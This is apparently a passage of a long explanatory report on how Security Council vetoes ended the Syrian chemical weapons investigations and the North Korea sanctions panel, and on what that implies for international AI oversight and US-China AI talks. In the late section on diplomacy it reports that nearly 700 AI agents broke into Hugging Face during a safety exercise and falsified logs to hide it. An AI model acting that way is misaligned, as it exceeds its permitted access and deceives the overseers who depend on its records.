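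Russia also warned that the mechanism helped terrorists, since much of the area was controlled by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat al-Nusra, which is on the UN's terrorism list. The monitors only partly addressed this concern, because they checked the cargo but not how it was eventually used. But Russia's veto ended even those checks at Bab al-Hawa, and donors then worried that aid would be easier to divert.

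Russia and China said that Western sanctions had caused much of the hardship and that the countries imposing them had no business lecturing others. The United States and European members answered that food and medicine were exempt. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*, France added that the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan paid for 90 per cent of humanitarian aid to Damascus, while Russia gave almost nothing. Exemptions do not always work, since banks may refuse even legal payments to a sanctioned country. After the earthquakes the United States issued a broader 180-day licence for relief transactions, which suggests it saw some need to reassure banks. The complaint about sanctions was a good reason to fix them, but it did not explain why closing a border crossing would help.

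Nebenzia called the 2023 vote a "show" meant to provoke his veto, as he had described the JIM vote in October 2017. The charge was weaker in 2023 because the sponsors had cut their proposed renewal from twelve months to nine, and the mandate had already expired when the Council voted.

### A debate after every veto

The 2022 and 2023 vetoes led to General Assembly meetings on Russia's use of the veto under a new rule. The Assembly had adopted the rule, a proposal led by Liechtenstein, by consensus on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Assembly's president must call a meeting within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The Assembly also invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the meeting. Permanent members that cast the veto may speak first but do not have to explain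 themselves. According to Security Council Report, all of them have chosen to speak so far.

France, Britain and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. France and Britain gave up little by sponsoring it, since neither had cast a veto since 1989. As for the United States, the Assembly was already discussing the subject of most of its vetoes, Israel and the Palestinians, in a long-running emergency session.

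Neither General Assembly debate on Syrian aid affected the outcome. The first took place on 21 July 2022, nine days after the Security Council had extended the authorisation for six months. The second was on 19 July 2023, six days after Syria's letter, and Polyanskiy called the new arrangement "a great achievement for all of us". Liechtenstein's ambassador urged the Assembly to consider what it could do itself to keep aid flowing, but no resolution followed.

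United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) counts 20 occasions since the rule began on which a veto blocked a draft or amendment. Fourteen led to a debate, and the Assembly took up the other six in emergency sessions. It adopted no resolutions in the debates but did adopt some in emergency sessions, which it could already hold before 2022. In September 2025 it asked its president to summarise each debate and include recommendations for action.

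The rule has made permanent members defend their vetoes before all the UN's members, and other governments can cite the record of these debates. There is little sign that it has made permanent members more reluctant to use the veto. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven drafts, the most in any year since 1986. One of those vetoes, cast by Russia in March, blocked the renewal of another mandate and ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

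## December 2024 to 2026: what inspectors found after Assad's fall

Assad fled to Russia on 8 December 2024 as rebel forces entered Damascus. The next day the OPCW's staff wrote to remind Syria that the Chemical Weapons Convention still applied to it. The new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had headed Jabhat al-Nusra and then its successor, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. On 8 February 2025 he met the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, and promised inspectors unrestricted access. Arias brought a member of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which Assad's government had never let into Syria.

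OPCW teams visited 23 sites over eight trips in 2025 and set up a continuous presence in Syria that November. Assad's government had declared 26 sites. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons activities, and it planned to visit them all. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council in January 2026 that Syria might have to declare at least two of the sites visited so far.

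Mines made some sites dangerous, and Turkey and Pakistan complained that Israeli air strikes were hindering the inspectors. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, an analysis on a Polish defence site, notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much the strikes obstructed the work. But a strike on a suspected site can destroy the documents and equipment that would show what happened there.

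### Hidden bombs and rockets

A team from the OPCW's Office of Special Missions went to Syria in early May 2026 and found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, along with related materials and documents. Syria's representative to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, listed more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals. The OPCW confirmed finding undeclared munitions and materials, but the figure of 70 comes from Syria. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 4 June that the find was "momentous". According to UN News, some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013.

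Syria then amended its declaration three times, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW called this its first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

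The bombs were empty, but the Convention classes unfilled munitions designed to deliver toxic chemicals as Category 3 chemical weapons. Destroying them removed a means of delivery but did not eliminate any toxic chemicals. The August operation did not cover the rockets or the sarin ingredients.

Defence24 reports that the OPCW still does not regard Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. Its staff have raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 may involve substantial quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Convention's members on 24 November 2026 that a team had identified more suspected equipment early that month. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) quotes Syria's emergency minister as saying that the country had by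 then handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. The inspectors still have to establish how much agent the old programme made, what became of it, and which of the suspected sites belonged to the programme.

### The attack on Kafr Zeita

The OPCW (2026) issued the IIT's fifth report, the first the team produced with Syrian help, on 21 January. It concerns a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016, while the JIM's offices were closed awaiting renewal. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, which landed about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more, but killed no one.

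The physical evidence was better than in most earlier cases because the FFM had received the cylinder in April 2017. The rust on its neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body, which is consistent with liquid chlorine running out of the top. The brass valve had turned red-brown, and tests for the team linked this change to chlorine gas. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show this colour, which corrosion soon covers. The team concluded that nobody could have staged the scene with a cylinder left over from an older attack.

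A ballistics expert calculated from the damage that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops and narrowed the source to a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast one above 550 metres, or a plane flying low. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. Only Syrian and Russian aircraft operated over the town at the time, and the team found no information that any state other than Syria was involved.

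Syria began cooperating late in the investigation. Officials handed over documents in September 2025, but security and logistical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita, and its experts expected to find little there after so many years. Russia could therefore repeat its 2017 complaint that investigators had not visited the scene. The complaint is weaker for Kafr Zeita than for Khan Shaykhun because laboratories could examine the munition.

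The team also traced responsibility further up the chain of command than the JIM had. It learned that the military's General Command had delegated to field commanders the authority to use chlorine, and it identified the commander whose forces controlled the helicopter, although the public version of its report redacts his name. It could not establish who had ordered this attack. The FFM did not confirm the use of chlorine at Kafr Zeita until January 2022, so even if the JIM had survived the 2017 votes, it would have had to wait years to take up the case.

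### False declaration, separate attributions

The 2026 finds almost completely settle the old dispute over whether Syria had an active chemical weapons programme after 2014. Assad's government had repeatedly denied this, and Britain's delegate told the Council in June that the discovery showed the denials were false. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and wanted a "depoliticised" examination.

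Russia had some reason to ask where the munitions came from. Al-Sharaa's government had controlled the country for 17 months before the find, and he had led the main armed group in Khan Shaykhun at the time of the sarin attack. But a forger would have had to make or plant dozens of bombs and rockets and produce a matching archive to incriminate a government that had already fallen. OPCW staff had also doubted Syria's declaration for 12 years, since long before the new authorities had anything to gain.

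The finds provide only indirect evidence about whether Assad's forces carried out the attacks that the JIM attributed to them. The published descriptions do not connect any recovered munition or document to any of the JIM's six attributions, and they do not contradict any of the six.

The hidden stock has no bearing on the three chlorine attacks at Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas, since anyone could get chlorine. The Kafr Zeita report gives some support to the JIM's findings on these attacks, because it adds another case of a Syrian helicopter dropping a chlorine cylinder. The IIT cites the three findings as part of the same pattern, but it could not reopen the JIM's cases, so the citation does not independently confirm them. The finds also have no bearing on the two mustard attacks that the JIM attributed to ISIL.

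The hidden bombs and sarin ingredients matter more for Khan Shaykhun. The government would have struggled to drop a sarin bomb there in 2017 if it had really given up its sarin programme in 2014, and their discovery largely removes that defence. It shows that the government could have carried out the attack, but not that it did. A larger hidden stock also left slightly more for someone to steal, though nobody has shown that anyone did.

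Assad's undeclared arsenal contained the same type of rocket that was used at Ghouta. This makes it harder to argue that rebels built the Ghouta rockets themselves, but it does not establish who fired them.

Investigators could still use the new material to test the JIM's work directly. Chemists could compare the recovered ingredients with the Khan Shaykhun sarin, and the archive may contain the flight plans that Syria never gave the JIM. Investigators could also compare the bombs with the disputed filler cap from the crater. Guldogan (2026), in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*, quotes Nakamitsu as saying the May find included "the same type of aerial bombs", but does not say which attack she was comparing them with.

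Such a comparison now depends on how thoroughly inspectors recorded the 42 bombs before their destruction. Russia's delegate had complained in January about accelerated on-site destruction, and the concern about destroying evidence is reasonable. The UN's account of the meeting includes no proof for his broader charge that the OPCW fabricated evidence.

### Syria regains its vote

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored by consensus the rights that Syria had lost in 2021, acting on a proposal with 67 sponsors. The decision cited "a significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. At the same session the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus (AP, 2026). With 19 issues unresolved, members were rewarding Syria's cooperation,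 not certifying that it had no chemical weapons left.

Russia had no vote on the decision. It lost its seat on the Executive Council by a single vote in 2023 and got only 51 votes when it tried to return in November 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. Its mission in The Hague still welcomed a political consensus on "closing" the Syrian file, according to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا ترحب بتوافق منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية بشأن إغلاق الملف الكيميائي السوري* (2026). That description overstated the decision, because the Council had said it would keep monitoring Syria and take further decisions as needed.

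China also wants the Syrian chemical weapons case closed. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, praised Syria's cooperation at the June meeting but said that the accountability work of the IIT and the Office of Special Missions went beyond the Convention. According to Xinhua's *中方强调叙利亚化武问题应尽早结案* (2026), he wanted the mechanisms on Syria to end as soon as the work there was finished. That makes sense for the inspectors who search for weapons, but less for those who identify who used them, since destroying the remaining weapons would not show who carried out past attacks. China has no veto in The Hague with which to enforce its timetable.

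Russia has kept its position on attribution since the fall of the government it was protecting. At the November conference its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the Syrian mechanism "illegitimate" and accused its supporters of encroaching on the Security Council's powers, according to TASS's *Russia warns of attempts to encroach on UN Security Council powers*. Russia now has a more direct interest in the argument, because if members accept the Syrian mechanism as a precedent, they could use it against Russia. At the same conference Britain accused Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

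Syria's position differs from both sides'. In November, its delegation asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and destruction so that the exceptional measures against it could end, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. Unlike Russia and China, it also wants the perpetrators prosecuted.

### Prosecutions

By September 2026 Syria had detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, including former senior military, political and technical officials. That month its UN envoy told the Security Council that the authorities were preparing a first court hearing. At the same meeting Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, again disputed the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026).

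The trials would be the first in Syria to test the evidence against defendants who can respond to it. The IIT says it compiled its records for the IIIM and the courts to use. Prosecutors now also have the old government's documents and can question former officials whom neither the JIM nor the IIT could question freely. They will still need to show who gave or carried out the orders, the weakest part of the international investigations.

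Defence24 warns that the government could use the proceedings to prosecute opponents selectively. The OPCW reported in January 2026 that Syria had not yet adopted the criminal legislation that the Convention requires, so its prosecutors may have to rely on ordinary offences such as murder. French judges issued a new warrant for Assad over Ghouta to replace the annulled one, but he remains in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over.

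## 2023 to 2026: proposals for shared AI oversight, and where a rival could block them

The JIM and the OPCW investigated breaches of a treaty that already banned chemical weapons. No comparable treaty limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but proposals for one have multiplied since 2023. In July of that year the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and Secretary-General Guterres welcomed calls for a UN body modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

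Under shared oversight, inspectors would first check whether governments and companies respect agreed limits on training and deploying AI systems. If someone broke a limit, or an AI system caused serious harm across a border, the overseers would also have to establish who was responsible. A body with halt authority could then order the developer to stop training the system or shut it down. A rival's power to obstruct any of these steps depends on who must agree before the inspectors can act.

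### A draft treaty with two vetoes

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

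The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations performed, known as FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Countries would also have to move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can enter.

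A Coalition Technical Body (CTB), led by a Director-General, would run the system day to day. An Executive Council above it would initially have only two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and gives each Council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB". Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat on the Council. The table shows what happens under the draft if one Council member refuses.

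| Decision | Rule | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing | The run does not start |
| Pause a run already under way | The technical body orders it; each Council member has a veto | The run continues |
| Tighten a limit urgently | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days; then the Council must approve | The old limit returns |
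| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | The Council must agree by consensus | No inspection |
| Find that a country broke the agreement | The Council decides | No official finding |
| Adopt the budget or appoint the Director-General | The Council decides | No new budget or no new head |
| Amend the agreement | The Council must agree by consensus | The text stays as it is |
| Act alone against a dangerous project | Any party may do so on credible evidence; the Council reviews it afterwards | Nothing, since no prior approval is needed |

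Under the proposal in the first row, a refusal favours caution because it stops a training run. The draft requires approval from both inspectors and states that "Either may withhold approval or require modifications." China could therefore stop an American company's training run before it began, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. Either country could also stop a British or Indian run of that size.

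Once training has begun, the advantage shifts to the country that wants to continue. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Read literally, the veto also applies to this order, so the United States could cancel a pause on an American system. China's inspector could not then stop the run by withdrawing approval, because the draft requires approval only before training starts.

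The 30-day rule would matter if AI developed faster than the treaty's limits assumed. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or which research is forbidden. "Such changes remain in effect for thirty days", after which they need the Council's approval. A refusal would end them, much as one veto ended the JIM's mandate, but the technical body would continue. The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31.

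Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a run just under the limit could produce a system that would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The draft also bans research that leads to such gains, so the limit should weaken more slowly than this. But the Council's members could disagree about how much progress continued, and the one that saw less danger would prevail.

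Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. The rule would do this well if the limits were strict enough from the start, because neither government could loosen them alone, but it would work badly if the limits turned out to be too loose.

### Inspections and findings that need the suspect's consent

The draft's commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections as its model, but the draft reverses their voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, and the accused state has no say. Under the draft, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", and members are not barred from deciding their own cases. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection. Either government could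 also protect an ally, as Russia protected Syria.

The host country would have to open the site to an approved inspection within 24 hours. But both the host country and the country that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some of the delay this could cause. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

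Attribution would face the same obstacle. The Executive Council must find that a country has broken the agreement before it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. That finding is presumably a proactive decision that needs consensus, so the Council could never officially find the United States or China in breach without that government's agreement. Russia could end the JIM but could not withdraw the JIM's finding on Khan Shaykhun, whereas under the draft a government in Russia's position could prevent such a finding from being made.

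The draft "shall be of unlimited duration", so its technical body has no end date like the one that let Russia close the JIM. But the Council adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and Article III includes no fallback if the Council's members cannot agree. A member could therefore deprive the technical body of money or a leader while remaining in the treaty. When opponents of attribution held up the OPCW's budget in 2018, the full Conference passed it anyway, but the AI draft has no larger assembly that could overrule the Council.

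Each new Council member would also get a veto. The commentary leaves open who might join the Council, though it mentions the permanent members of the Security Council among the states that would join the treaty only if it served their interests. Giving Russia a seat might bring it into the agreement, but would also give it more power over AI inspectors than it ever had over the OPCW.

### What a refusal would not stop

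Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence, so neither would depend entirely on the joint body. The technical body would have to give both governments all its information unfiltered. The draft also protects whistleblowers and obliges countries to offer them asylum. If China blocked an inspection, the United States might still learn what was at the site, but it would have to persuade other governments with its own intelligence. Western governments were in that position over Syria whenever no international body had attributed an attack.

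The draft would let a government that lost patience take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the government would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but it would presumably need consensus to find the action unjustified, so a Council member that had taken the action could block a finding against itself.

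Under the draft, governments also agree not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation or retaliate against it. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after a strike on its own territory. The deterrent is probably more credible against smaller countries, which would also have no vote on the Council.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors, as a precedent for enforcement. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept UN disarmament inspectors out for almost four years. Using force to back up an inspection system can therefore end the inspections.

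Any country could also leave with twelve months' notice, though it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The commentary mentions stronger devices, such as kill switches that each side could use on the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

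### Bodies modelled on the IAEA and the OPCW

Other proposals use an existing organisation as a model. Wasil (2024), in the Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, reviews the idea of an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an idea that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also raised. Such a body would typically set safety standards, inspect developers and help countries respond to emergencies. Some proposals would have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

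Wasil describes what such a body would do but not how it would vote. If it copied the IAEA's rules, no single country could stop it from making a finding. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, decides most questions by majority and gives no member a veto. In 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council over Iran's objections. A single government could not block an AI body with the OPCW's rules either. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council "emulates" the IAEA Board, but they did not adopt its voting rule.

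Binding sanctions would also still be subject to vetoes in the Security Council, and the inspected country could deny access, as Syria did to the IIT. In February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the additional inspection rules it had accepted. The IAEA could report that it had lost access, but it could not force Iran to restore it.

Wasil also discusses a joint international laboratory, the only place where countries would allow research on the most advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed the idea, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Countries would still need inspectors to look for secret projects elsewhere, and a country could still block them.

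A different proposal, called Chips for Peace, would unite the United States and its allies around common safety rules and controls on chip exports. China would have no vote to block the group, but the group's safety rules would not bind China.

### What writers on AI have taken from Syria

Wasil uses Syria mainly as a lesson about punishing violations. He writes that the OPCW found Syria in violation of the Convention in 2021 and suspended its privileges, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council because Russia supported Syria. He concludes that international institutions are valuable for verification, but that disputes between major powers can prevent enforcement.

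The account's conclusion is sound, but it gets the order of events wrong. Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical attacks in February 2017, four years before the OPCW suspended Syria's rights. Russia cast no veto on chemical weapons in Syria after April 2018. After the OPCW acted in 2021, the prospect of a Russian veto probably made another sanctions draft pointless.

Wasil also writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but the Convention forbids this. He says Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW", but it lost its seat on the Executive Council, in a 2023 election, and stayed in the organisation. That loss was not a penalty for the American government's finding that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, which Wasil mentions first, because the finding came in 2024.

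Wasil's larger omission is the JIM and the vetoes that ended it. He presents verification as the part that works and enforcement as the part that great powers can block. But in 2017 Russia blocked the investigators, before any new vote on sanctions. An AI oversight body could likewise lose its power to identify violators, even if its members had never agreed on penalties. The OPCW's later work partly supports Wasil's confidence in verification, because the IIT named perpetrators without the Security Council's permission, though only after a long delay.

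Scher and colleagues treat the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for requiring countries to register their AI chips within 120 days. Under the convention, countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But Syria's declaration left out munitions that inspectors found only in 2026, and a chip register could also be incomplete.

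The AI draft uses intelligence, whistleblowers and records of chip sales as well as declarations. Large data centres are also harder to hide than a store of empty bombs because they use a lot of electricity. But when other evidence makes a site suspicious, the draft relies on a challenge inspection, which the suspected state could block if it sat on the Council.

### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

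By late November 2026 no international body was known to have the power to verify limits on AI development, identify who breached them or order a halt. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but its 40 members assess research and cannot inspect anyone. Public accounts of the talks between the United States and China do not mention plans for a joint inspectorate.

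According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to the first of those talks, in Switzerland in 2024, to discuss the danger of AI escaping human control. The Chinese side treated this danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Later that year in Peru, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not provide for inspectors.

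Donald Trump's administration at first showed little interest in continuing. This changed in 2026 after the company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both the US and Chinese governments. In September the two governments held a first AI dialogue, which the Chinese commerce ministry placed under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If China keeps the talks under those consultations, a trade dispute could interrupt them.

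Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. The White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

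The channel is meant to let either side warn the other quickly about a serious incident. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

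In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need laws or rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger. This had already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

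A warning channel has no mandate that a rival could veto, but it works only while both sides choose to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would also carry each government's own account of an incident. If the governments disagreed about whose system was responsible, there would be no neutral investigator to settle the dispute.

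Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An unwritten understanding gives each side little to verify. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

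The Security Council has discussed AI without trying to govern it. On 23 September 2026 it heard from executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a licensing system for the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls at that meeting, while China called for shared global governance.

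These positions currently make the United States the most open opponent of a Council body on AI, but they may not be firm. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", yet after Shenzhen he also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's support for global governance is also untested, because nobody has asked it to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

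Latvia, which held the Council's presidency in November, scheduled a ministerial debate on new technologies and conflict for the 24th. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said beforehand that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI, and that this was the General Assembly's job. Latvia and Greece have set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first session that month. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

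## Does the Syrian record apply to AI, and which designs would survive a veto?

Russia closed the JIM to protect an ally from a body investigating weapons that nearly every government had renounced. An AI oversight body would work under different conditions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology also apply to comparing it with chemical weapons. AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ a good deal, because it helps to learn that an old arrangement would fail for AI.

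### Where the comparison fits and where it does not

The biggest difference from the Syrian case is who would be inspected. The JIM's mandate covered only Syria, so Russia was protecting an ally. An AI body would mainly inspect the United States and China, which would also hold the vetoes under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A government usually has a stronger motive to stop an investigation of itself than one of an ally.

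The United States or China would also lose more by closing an AI inspection body than Russia lost by ending the JIM, because each would want the inspectors to watch the other. Russia did not need the JIM to learn anything about its rivals. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, scored between 54 and 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, scored 19. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections. The scores depend on weights they chose, but the gap is wide.

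This protection lasts only while both sides fear being cheated more than they dislike being inspected. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

Mutual inspection may also be a poor way to settle accusations. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties. But international institutions did the checking in nine of the 13 cases where the purpose was to investigate a suspicion, although they ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the United States and China could handle routine checks between themselves and still need a third party when one accused the other. A veto could shut down that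 third party.

Delay would do more harm with AI. The JIM's replacement issued its first report almost 29 months after the JIM closed. If the trend in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite continued for that long, a fixed limit on training computation would allow systems that once needed 14 times as much. Annual votes do have one advantage, because a mandate written for one generation of AI systems may not suit the next.

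Breaches of an AI agreement may also leave less evidence than chemical attacks do. Chemists could compare the Khan Shaykhun sarin with samples of Syria's old stockpile, and examine the Kafr Zeita gas cylinder long after it fell. The developer of an AI system would hold the best evidence about it, such as training logs and saved versions of the model, and could alter or delete it. In Syria, doctors and rescue workers collected samples, but the main witnesses to a secret training run would be the developer's own employees. Investigators might be able to tell from chips and electricity use that someone had trained a large system, but not what it could do. If an AI investigative body closed and was replaced two years later, the new body might have little left to investigate.

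### The panel that monitored North Korea

Russia used its veto in a similar way in March 2024, while it was itself under investigation. The Council had created a panel of experts in 2009 to help the committee that oversees sanctions on North Korea. The panel had eight members, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Council renewed it unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March Russia vetoed the next renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April.

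The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea sanctions panel because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations during the previous year (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024) reports that the veto came weeks after the panel said it was investigating reported arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed".

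Russia's representative instead argued that the sanctions were out of date and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. China also objected to open-ended sanctions. That complaint was reasonable, but it concerned the sanctions, not the panel, and according to Malta most members would have accepted a technical rollover of the panel while they discussed it. The sponsors had also offered to review the sanctions by April 2025. After the vote, Russia's representative said that Western governments wanted the panel "to channel unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation", which comes close to confirming the American explanation.

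The negotiations are also good evidence about how end dates affect what survives a veto. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date. Russia proposed requiring the Council to renew them every year, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), but the other members left this out of the draft. When Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, the panel lapsed but the sanctions remained in force.

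Seven months earlier, Russia had vetoed the renewal of sanctions over Mali and of the panel of experts that reported on them. The panel's last report was dated 3 August 2023 and the veto came on 30 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023). Mali's government had asked for the sanctions to end, but Russia's own draft would have kept them for a final year and dissolved only the panel, according to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure*. Only Russia voted for that draft. The United States accused Russia of trying to hide the conduct of Wagner, the Russian mercenary group fighting in Mali. The sanctions had an end date, so they lapsed along with the panel.

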